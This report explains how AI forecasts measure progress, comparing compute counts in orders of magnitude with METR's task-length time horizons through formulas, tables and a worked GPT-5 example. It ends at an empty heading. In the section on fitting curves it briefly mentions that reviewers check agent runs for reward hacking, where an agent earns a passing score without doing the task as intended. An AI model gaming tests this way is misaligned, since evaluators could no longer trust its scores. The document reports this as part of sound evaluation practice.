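# Compute counts and task-length doubling times as measures of AI progress in forecasts and scenarios

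## Two ways of measuring AI progress over time

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) predict what AI systems will be able to do at a later date, and scenarios describe how the world might get there, often month by month. Both extrapolate from quantities that can be measured today, and since 2024 they have relied mainly on two. One is compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model. The other is the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs to do them. Writers usually report growth in compute in factors of ten and growth in task length as a doubling time.

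Descriptions in words cannot be extrapolated in this way. In the long essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, compared the company's 2019 model GPT-2 with a preschooler and its 2023 model GPT-4 with a smart high-school student. The comparison illustrates four years of progress, but it gives no rate and so cannot be used to date the next stage. Aschenbrenner got a date by tying the comparison to compute. Companies seemed on course to repeat the increase in compute and the improvement in methods between the two models by the end of 2027, so he expected another jump of similar size.

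The same procedure works with task length, and because it uses a number and a rate, a forecaster can find out quickly when a forecast is wrong. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast from January of that year. It started from a measurement by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems and that Cotra has since joined. METR had found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer about five hours. Task lengths had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours in case the recent pace was faster. Seven weeks later, in early March, Cotra judged it much too conservative, because METR had put the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. That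 estimate was loose, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Compute measures what a company puts into a model, while task length measures what the finished system can do. Outsiders can often anticipate growth in compute, because a company that wants a far larger training run in two years has to order chips and secure electricity well beforehand. But inferring a model's abilities from its compute requires a further claim about how the two are related. Task length requires no such claim to describe present abilities, but a forecaster projecting it into the future has only the past record to go on. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, points out that METR's calculation does not use the models' release dates. The exponential growth on METR's graph is therefore an observed regularity rather than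 an assumption of the method, but the method also offers no reason why the growth should continue.

### Compute and orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, so the number of OOMs is the base-10 logarithm of the growth factor. Growth from 1 to 100 is two OOMs, and growth by a factor of 3 is about half an OOM, because 3 times 3 is roughly 10. People can add OOMs instead of multiplying growth factors. For example, half an OOM a year for four years makes two OOMs, or a hundredfold increase.

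Researchers usually count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The research group Epoch AI, whose estimates Aschenbrenner reproduces, estimates that training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and training GPT-4 took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵, roughly 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude more.

Effective compute adjusts the count of raw operations for improvements in method by multiplying it by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If a new training method reaches the old performance with a tenth of the calculation, effective compute rises by one order of magnitude (OOM) with no additional hardware. Epoch AI measures such gains by retraining a small model with and without the improvement. A gain of 2x means that the improved version predicts text equally well with half the compute. Effective compute therefore has to be estimated rather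 than counted, and outsiders have had to infer much of it since the leading companies stopped publishing their efficiency gains. Aschenbrenner put its growth at about one OOM a year, half from hardware and half from algorithms. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, assumes about 1.2 OOMs, or 15x, a year.

Compute counts usually refer to training. Inference-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to work on a task, and users can increase it without further training. For example, Google's Minerva model produced 64 answers to each problem on a high-school competition mathematics test and chose the most common one. Naively, this would take 64 times as much compute as a single attempt, but Aschenbrenner estimated that it was closer to 20 times because the computer can reuse part of the work.

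### Task length in human working time

The output measure is called the time horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), introduced it as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. An agent is a model that has tools and can take many steps in a row. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve to find the task length at which the agent's chance of success falls to one half. On the original task set, GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes.

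In the task set, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a person about a minute. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, when the rules have to be worked out from examples, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours.

A two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works. METR explains this on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nguyen and Fithian likewise leave the AI's running time out of their calculation. An agent that runs all night on an easy job has therefore not shown an overnight horizon. Repeating a task does not lengthen it either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour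 task done a thousand times, because many workers could split them up.

A 50% horizon depends on both which tasks an agent can do and how reliably it does them. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports MIT Technology Review's view that people often misinterpreted METR's graph because its measures are complex.

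### Converting between doubling times and orders of magnitude

A doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. With a doubling time of seven months, a horizon of one hour becomes two hours after seven months and four hours after fourteen. Turning this into yearly growth takes one step. If the doubling time is d months, a year contains 12/d doublings, and each of them multiplies the quantity by 2:

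growth per year = 2^(12/d)

The base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.301, so every doubling adds 0.301 OOMs:

OOMs per year = 0.301 × 12/d, or about 3.6/d

A doubling time of seven months gives about 1.7 doublings a year (12/7), or 3.3x growth. A doubling time of four months gives three doublings a year, or 8x growth, and one of 3.6 months gives three and a third, or almost exactly 10x.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | OOMs per year | A one-hour horizon after two years |
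|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 3.3x | 0.5 | about 11 hours |
| 4 months | 8x | 0.9 | 64 hours |
| 3.6 months | about 10x | 1.0 | about 100 hours |

Doubling times that differ by only a few months lead to large differences within two years, as the last column shows. Seven months is the long-run figure. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days, which corresponds to task length growing 2.9x to 4.6x a year. METR (2026) repeated the calculation in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks for the newer models and got 196 days. Newsroom America gives four months for the same graph. That is much closer to METR's results for recent models alone, since Kwa and colleagues had already measured 143 days for 2024 models.

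Forecasters quote the doubling time more readily than the horizon of any one model, with good reason, since it is less sensitive to measurement error. Kwa and colleagues note that if the task set contains easy tasks, the estimates for all models rise together and the slope hardly changes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the trend by allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error equals 1.2 doublings, so it would shift a forecast date by about eight months on a seven-month trend and by about four on a 3.6-month one. A shift of that size is tolerable for many purposes, whereas the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the length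 of the forecast.

The formula also converts OOMs per year into a doubling time in months. Training compute that grows by half an OOM a year, the trend Aschenbrenner used, doubles about every 7.2 months. This is nearly the same as METR's long-run doubling time for task length, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't make the two measures interchangeable. An OOM of compute is ten times as much calculation, while an OOM of task length means tasks that take a person ten times as long. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, training compute rose 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs, on the estimates Aschenbrenner cites. The time horizon rose from 2 seconds to about 4 minutes, using Nguyen and Fithian's figure for GPT-4, which is about 120 times, or roughly 2 OOMs. The gap is wide, though the comparison is crude because the two horizons come from different versions of the task set.

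Converting between compute and task length therefore requires a separate argument. Redwood Research's post estimates what more compute would yield for AI systems that already match top human experts, but it does not express the gains in task length. The post's guess is that each further order of magnitude of effective compute could yield three times as many copies running at 1.25 times the speed, with each copy better by a little over one standard deviation of human professional ability. The post includes a caveat that it is more speculative than its author's usual work.

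A tenfold increase in task length can represent a small or a large increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard 228 of METR's tasks were for 26 AI models and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much easier step for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

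### From one measure to several

Aschenbrenner's essay appeared in June 2024 and popularized the phrase "counting the OOMs". METR announced its time-horizon results on 19 March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, followed in April 2025 and drew on both measures. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind that scenario, released the AI Futures Model, a mathematical model for forecasting AI. METR has since published newer measurements, most recently in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, on 20 November 2026.

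Forecasters hold roughly four views about what to measure. Some would keep counting compute because investment plans reveal it in advance. Others prefer to measure task length directly and extend its trend. A third group combines the two, assuming that growth in compute drives growth in task length. The rest prefer other measures. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges results from many tests into a single score but loses the easily understood unit of human time. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, wants forecasters to use records of how AI performs in everyday work inside companies such as OpenAI and Google, where the tasks it manages are far shorter than the benchmark trends imply.

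## The case for counting compute

Forecasters who count compute argue that AI models have improved mainly because companies trained them with more computation and used that computation more efficiently. Both trends have been fairly steady for over a decade, so projecting them forward should show roughly how good future models will be. The best-known statement of this view is *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner calls it "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, will arrive by 2027. He also had a financial interest in the subject. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay after OpenAI fired him in April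 2024.

### Three sources of progress

Aschenbrenner attributes AI progress to more training compute, more efficient algorithms, and "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. He combines the first two into a single measure, effective compute, which does not include unhobbling.

The compute used to train leading models grew by about half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year for roughly fifteen years. Under Moore's law, chip performance improved by only 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade, so most of the growth came from companies buying far more chips and from chipmakers tailoring their designs to AI. Growth was faster between GPT-2 and GPT-4. GPT-3 used about 2 OOMs more compute than GPT-2 after only a year, because OpenAI went from a small experiment to a whole data center. GPT-4 then required a new cluster of chips.

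The best data on algorithmic progress come from ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2021, the compute needed for a given score fell by about half an OOM a year, or a hundredfold every four years. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with more uncertainty. Aschenbrenner counts only 1 to 2 OOMs for the period from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2, and OpenAI has said that it finished GPT-4's main training in 2022, which leaves about two years for developing new methods.

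Prices give a rough check on how much better methods have contributed. GPT-4 cost users about as much at launch as GPT-3 had, although it was far more capable. The cost of running a model depends roughly on its size, and under the standard rule for dividing training compute between model size and data, size grows by half as many orders of magnitude as compute. If running costs stayed flat despite that growth, better methods must have supplied about half of the growth in effective compute. Aschenbrenner calls his own calculation naive, because some methods make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train.

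Unhobbling is easiest to see in mathematics. A person who had to answer a hard problem with the first thing that came to mind would usually fail, and until about 2022 people used language models this way. Prompting the model to reason step by step removed the handicap. Tools, longer inputs and further training after the main run have had similar effects. On a set of agent tasks at METR, the base version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time. The version OpenAI released, built on the same base model, succeeded 20% of the time, and later versions of that model with better tools and training reached nearly 40%.

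### Adding up the OOMs

The expected repeat of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 rests on this sum, in OOMs:

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Next four years at trend rates | Aschenbrenner's range to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 | 2 | 2–3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 | 4 | 3–6, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | base model to chatbot | not counted | chatbot to agent |

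The trend rates alone give 4 OOMs (a factor of 10,000), which is less than the previous jump. The best guess of 5 OOMs (a factor of 100,000) requires one more. Faster hardware growth could provide it, since Aschenbrenner considered 2 OOMs from hardware very likely and 3 plausible, if a company built a cluster costing $100 billion or more. The trends would also run for longer than four years, because GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and the end of 2027 is 4.75 years later.

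Later measurements make the higher figure easier to defend. *Trends in AI*, as updated by Epoch AI in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOMs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1x a year since 2010 for the most notable AI models, or 0.6 OOMs. With 0.7 OOMs a year from hardware and 0.5 from algorithms, the total over four years is 4.8 OOMs. If the fifth OOM were not reached in time, a forecaster using the essay's rate of one OOM a year would have to move the date back by about a year, a small change to the argument.

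The rest of Aschenbrenner's argument is an analogy with schooling. If about five OOMs, together with unhobbling, separate the preschooler from the high-school student, five more should lead to models that outperform people with PhDs, and further unhobbling should turn chatbots into agents that can work alone on a project for weeks. AI research matters especially to the forecast because he expects automated researchers to find better algorithms. He thinks millions of them could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and the old yearly rates would then no longer apply.

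### Tokens as working time

One form of unhobbling in the essay concerns how long a model can usefully work on a problem. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In 2024, on Aschenbrenner's estimate, GPT-4 could reason coherently for some hundreds of tokens. He compares this with a person who thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week:

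| Tokens a model can use coherently | Human working time | Inference-time compute compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | the same |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 OOM more |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 2 OOMs more |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 3 OOMs more |
| Millions | Several months | 4 OOMs more |

At 100 tokens a minute, a person processes 6,000 tokens in an hour and 240,000 in a 40-hour week. A million tokens is about four weeks of work, so several months of work takes several million.

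Aschenbrenner's compute account included a notion of task length nine months before METR announced its time horizons, but the two measure different things. METR measures a task by how long it would take a person, regardless of how long the AI works. Aschenbrenner counts the AI's tokens and converts them into time at the speed a human thinks. If an agent spends a million tokens on a job a person could do in ten minutes, it has worked for a month by his conversion, but METR would still count the job as a ten-minute task. His table measures inference-time compute in units of human time, and it describes ability only if each of the AI's tokens accomplishes about as much as a token of human thought.

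Aschenbrenner also suggests how much training compute longer thinking could replace, based on a 2021 study by Jones of programs that play the board game Hex. In that study, 1.2 OOMs of extra compute during play made up for about 1 OOM less in training. If language models behaved similarly, the 4 OOMs between minutes and months of thinking would equal a little over 3 OOMs of training compute, very roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Results from a board game with fixed rules are weak evidence for this, and Aschenbrenner presents it only as a possibility.

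### Why forecast from inputs

Forecasters have much better grounds for predicting computing capacity in 2028 than for predicting models' time horizons. Gigawatt data centers take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so many of the sites that will matter in 2028 are already known. For example, Epoch AI expects that by January 2028 Meta's Hyperion site will have the computing capacity of 3.7 million H100s (Nvidia chips that analysts use as a common unit for AI hardware), more than twice that of the largest data center today.

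When a company keeps its models secret, outsiders can also estimate its computing power from its data center capacity and spending. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centers it rents had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses the specifications of Nvidia's chips to convert these figures into about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported $16 billion of cloud spending in 2025 gives a broadly similar result. By the power-based figures, the company's total computing power grew about 4x a year.

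Some forecasts start even further up the supply chain. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many AI chips could be made from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a part that limits chip production. They concluded that the hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones.

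Because compute is physical, a forecaster can also estimate when its growth has to slow. Aschenbrenner expected spending on the largest clusters to reach $100 billion to $1 trillion by the end of the decade, after which it could grow only about as fast as the economy. By then, chipmakers would have made most of the gains from specializing their chips, and AI companies would already employ much of the available talent. He therefore projected more than 10 orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute this decade and a much slower pace after the early 2030s.

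Aschenbrenner argues that people's uncertainty is about how many OOMs AGI will take, and that a forecast should spread its probability over OOMs before converting them to years. Suppose that AGI needs between 1 and 10 more OOMs, with each number equally likely. If effective compute grows by one OOM a year for five years and by 0.2 a year after that, half of the probability falls in the first five years and the other half is spread over the next 25. On this reasoning, AGI is likely this decade, but if it does not arrive by then, a long wait is likely. A trend in task length has no built-in limit comparable to this slowdown in compute growth.

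Compute counts also apply to every field. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so a forecaster who uses them to predict progress in law or biology has to argue that the trend carries over. An OOM of training compute is the same whatever the model is used for, and larger models have tended to improve on school exams, mathematics and programming together. But a count of OOMs does not indicate which abilities will come first, and Aschenbrenner himself allows that robotics may lag.

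### The supply in late 2026

The newest figures from Epoch AI show that the supply of AI computing power is still growing quickly, though more slowly than the compute used in training runs has. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year (0.4 OOMs) since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) add in *The Epoch Brief* that there are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but that these are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips.

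Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than raw computing capacity. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares that figure with growth of 2.6x in raw computing capacity. At these rates, capacity to run agents doubles every five and a half months and raw computing capacity every nine. The rates differ because how fast a chip can run a finished model depends only partly on its arithmetic speed. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, also accounts for memory and communication between chips, both of which have improved in newer hardware.

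Training runs have grown faster than chip sales, at 5x a year compared with 2.5x, partly because the leading AI companies have been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies together used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their combined compute starts at 20% of the world total and grows 4x a year while the total grows 3x, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. If the world total grows 2.6x a year instead, their share doubles in just over a year and a half.

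After that, the leading companies could grow only as fast as the whole industry. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining growth of 4x a year would then require the industry's capital spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, and considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Money is already tight by one measure, as Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. Progress wouldn't stop at once, because companies could keep adding chips at a constant rate and finding better algorithms. But a forecaster who extends 0.7 OOMs a year of training compute to 2030 is also assuming dramatically faster economic growth, which the compute trend alone doesn't imply.

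### From OOMs to abilities

The weakest part of the essay's argument is the comparison with school pupils. The forecast about AI researchers depends on it, because the arithmetic gives only a number of OOMs. Aschenbrenner concedes that the comparison is "difficult and flawed" and that GPT-4 was better than a good high-school student at some things and worse at others. There is also no reason why equal numbers of OOMs should bring equal gains in educational level, or why such gains should lead to the ability to do AI research, which requires memory and judgment over months as well as knowledge.

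He also has a better argument, which is that performance on actual tests improves smoothly with compute. OpenAI's GPT-4 announcement showed a consistent trend on coding problems over six orders of magnitude of compute. People who ignored such trends forecast badly. In 2021 the best models solved about 5% of the problems in MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and the researchers who built it doubted that larger models alone would get far. Within a year the best models solved 50%, well above what professional forecasters had expected, and by 2024 they solved over 90%. This is good evidence that more effective compute brings better models. It is much weaker evidence for the 2027 date, because nobody had identified a test score at which a model could replace an AI researcher.

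A shortage of training data could also have stopped added compute from improving models. Meta had already trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and one large crawl of the web contained about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. Repeating the same data stops helping after about 16 passes. Aschenbrenner took seriously the possibility that a data shortage would stall progress, but guessed that companies would get around it with synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and is rewarded for solving them. His guess looks right so far, because the leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen faster since late 2024 than it did before.

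Including unhobbling in the count is harder to defend because it has no unit. Aschenbrenner cites several conversions into effective compute. Step-by-step reasoning was worth more than 10x on mathematics. Training on human feedback made a small model as popular with human raters as one more than 100 times larger. An Epoch AI survey of such techniques found gains of 5x to 30x on many benchmarks. These figures can't be added, because they come from different tests and one measures model size rather than compute. Aschenbrenner says only that the gains are roughly similar in magnitude to those from hardware and algorithms. If so, he did not count the part of the forecast that turns chatbots into agents, which matters most for automating research.

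### How reasoning models changed the accounting

Three months after the essay appeared, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Reasoning models shifted compute away from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and toward reinforcement learning and answering each question.

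A single figure for training compute describes a reasoning model poorly. When the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a base model to make R1-Zero, the share of problems the model solved on a difficult mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71%, with no change in pretraining compute. A model's score also depends on how long users let it reason, and training figures do not include that compute.

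Epoch AI reports that the leading score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. It estimates that training compute has grown along a single trend of 5x a year since 2020, so someone who tracked only training compute would have missed the acceleration in capabilities.

Compute figures have also become scarcer. Epoch AI has limited data on the training of closed models after early 2025. It estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but a company might have done a larger one without disclosing enough for an estimate. Figures for final training runs also leave out much of the compute that companies use. Epoch AI found from media reports that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments.

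Defenders of compute can answer that Aschenbrenner foresaw much of this in the essay. In its table of tokens, he forecast that models would learn to use far more inference-time compute, and he suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach them. Reinforcement learning and inference also run on the same chips as pretraining, so a forecaster can count all of a company's compute. Epoch AI now does this in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which presents estimates for five leading developers that combine research, training and inference.

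Counting a company's total compute for the year ties the measure to chips and power again, but it doesn't distinguish between models the company releases in the same year. It also makes the supply of inference more important. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. If so, the available chips may limit how much long reasoning companies can sell, whatever their models can do.

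### The forecasts after one year

An independent audit compared Aschenbrenner's forecasts with public data through June 2025, a year after publication, and found that the predicted pace had roughly held. The audit mainly covered inputs and money, so it tests the arithmetic but not the school-pupil analogy.

| Quantity | Aschenbrenner's path | Public data in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.5 OOMs a year from GPT-4 | Grok 3 about 0.4 OOMs above the path, Claude Opus 4 about 0.24 below |
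| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.5 OOMs a year | 0.4 to 0.8 OOMs a year |
| AI investment in 2025 | about $300 billion | about $320 billion planned by four companies, not all of it for AI |
| AI chips shipped in 2025 | 15–20 million | 12–16 million |
| Largest training cluster in mid-2025 | about 300,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 to 150,000 in the largest known training runs |
| AI revenue of a leading company in early 2025 | $10 billion a year | $13 billion a year at Microsoft |

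The result for algorithms is less favorable than it looks. The audit estimated that new methods since GPT-4 had saved between 3.5x and 10x, and it spread those savings over 15 months. But GPT-4 was 27 months old by June 2025, and over that period the savings come to only 0.24 to 0.44 OOMs a year. The audit also rated unhobbling as on track, at about 0.56 OOMs a year (range 0.2 to 0.9). Aschenbrenner's chapter gives no yearly number for unhobbling, so that rating is weak evidence of whether he was right.

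Later data support his forecast for the largest cluster. Epoch AI now estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, reached 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, exactly on his projected path, although this figure is the site's capacity rather than the size of a training run. The record for a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is almost exactly half an OOM a year. The essay projected about a million H100-equivalents for 2026, and Epoch AI puts the current leader, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million.

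Revenue has matched Aschenbrenner's forecast less closely. He expected it to double every six months and reach $100 billion a year at a leading company by mid-2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, from $9 billion to $30 billion, and Epoch AI cites reports that it was approaching $45 billion by May, less than half of his figure.

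## The case for measuring task length

Better training, new tools and longer reasoning can all improve an AI agent without adding to its pretraining compute. Task length includes these gains because it is measured by testing the finished agent, and this is a large part of the case for using it. A forecaster doesn't have to convert step-by-step reasoning into orders of magnitude of compute, or guess how many of them separate a chatbot from an automated researcher. But the measure requires a test that still works after models have improved enormously, and METR collected more than 2,500 hours of timed human work to build one.

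The idea of judging AI systems by task length is older than METR's measurements. Kwa and colleagues credit earlier work, including a 2020 report by Cotra that related training compute to the length of the tasks an AI would need to do to transform society. They also cite Richard Ngo's 2023 proposal to rate AI systems by how much time human experts would need to match them. Ngo's "1-month AGI" would outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for the same task.

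### Choosing and timing the tasks

METR's original suite had 170 tasks, and 97 of them came from HCAST, a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Another seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that each take about eight hours. In one, the agent has to make a training script run as fast as possible without changing what it does, and in another, predict the best design for a large training run from much smaller experiments.

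The remaining 66, which METR calls software atomic actions (SWAA), are single steps that take people 1 to 30 seconds. In one, the agent chooses which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR needed tasks this short because GPT-3 scored zero on everything in the other two collections. Its researchers wrote the SWAA tasks before running any model on them, so that the models' results could not influence the choice of tasks.

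A computer program scores each task. When the program gives a graded score, METR sets a threshold at about the level of human performance and counts any score above it as a success.

For HCAST, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in an app that timed them more precisely, because the usual setup added seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt. Human participants in RE-Bench had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR rates each problem at eight hours and requires an agent to reach the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours.

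The length of an HCAST or SWAA task is the geometric mean of the successful human times, which METR calculates by multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. A few people take several times as long as everyone else, and the geometric mean limits the effect of these slow attempts. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts AI success better than the ordinary average does. For 21 HCAST tasks, they had no usable human times and estimated the length instead.

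METR leaves out people's failed attempts, partly because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI, such as boredom or interruptions. This probably makes the long tasks look shorter than they are, since people often failed more than half of their attempts at them. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, the AI models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

METR also calculated a time horizon for its human contractors, as if they were an AI model. The result was only about an hour and a half, although METR had paid them to spend up to eight hours on a task. At face value, this would put them behind GPT-5. Kwa and colleagues consider the figure artificially low, because the payment scheme made it worthwhile to give up early on a hard task and start another. That explanation seems reasonable, but it also means that a model with a two-hour horizon is not directly comparable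 to a person who has two hours to work.

### Fitting a curve to each agent

To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that lets the model use tools and returns the results to it. METR tests the setup on a small separate set of tasks, then runs the agent six times on every task in the main suite, for about 1,000 runs in total. The original study used about eight runs per task. Reviewers check for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, and make sure the agent had enough tokens to finish. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

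METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts any number into a probability. When a task is as long as the agent's horizon, the two logarithms cancel, and the chance of success is σ(0), or one half.

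For each agent, METR finds the values of h and β that best fit the agent's successes and failures. METR gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. Each task in a family of n similar tasks has a weight of 1/√n, so nine crossword tasks together count as much as three unrelated tasks.

The method is a variant of item response theory, which psychologists use to analyze exams. They normally estimate how hard each question is from the answers of the people who took the exam. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans to complete. This lets METR calculate an agent's horizon without knowing how any other agent did, but the result's accuracy depends on how well working time measures difficulty.

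Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's announcement date and fits a straight line to get the trend. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

### A worked example: GPT-5

GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong (tdo, 2025) gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. The logistic curve has two unknowns, so these two points determine it.

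An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The 50% horizon is 137/25 = 5.48 times the 80% horizon, which is 2.45 doublings. The slope is therefore:

β = 1.386 / 2.45 ≈ 0.56 per doubling of task length

An eight-hour task is 480 minutes long, or 1.81 doublings above the horizon. Multiplying 1.81 by the slope gives about 1.02, and σ(−1.02) is about 0.26. GPT-5 would thus have about a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task. The same calculation gives the rest of the curve:

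| Human time for the task | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, both below and above the horizon. Each doubling of task length multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57. A company could expect it to complete about a quarter of suitable eight-hour jobs and still fail a fifth of 25-minute ones.

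The slope is gentle partly because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If an agent had the same risk of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon is less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, as one would expect if some short tasks contain something the model can't do and some long ones are mostly routine.

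The 25-minute figure is also less certain than the 137-minute one. It falls in the 2-to-30-minute range, where Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get harder as they get longer. If the success rate hardly changes with task length, small differences in the results can greatly change the estimated length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time.

The formula can also give a 99% horizon, which for GPT-5 would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish such figures because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few faulty tasks could change the answer a lot. This makes the measure less useful for work where errors have serious consequences.

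However, the choice between 50% and 80% success makes little difference to the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207 days, although the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. GPT-5's 50% horizon is 5.48 times its 80% horizon. At that ratio, a forecaster who requires 80% success would expect models to reach any given task length about 17 months later than one who requires 50%, based on the long-run trend, or nine months later if horizons double every 3.6 months.

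### From seconds to a working week

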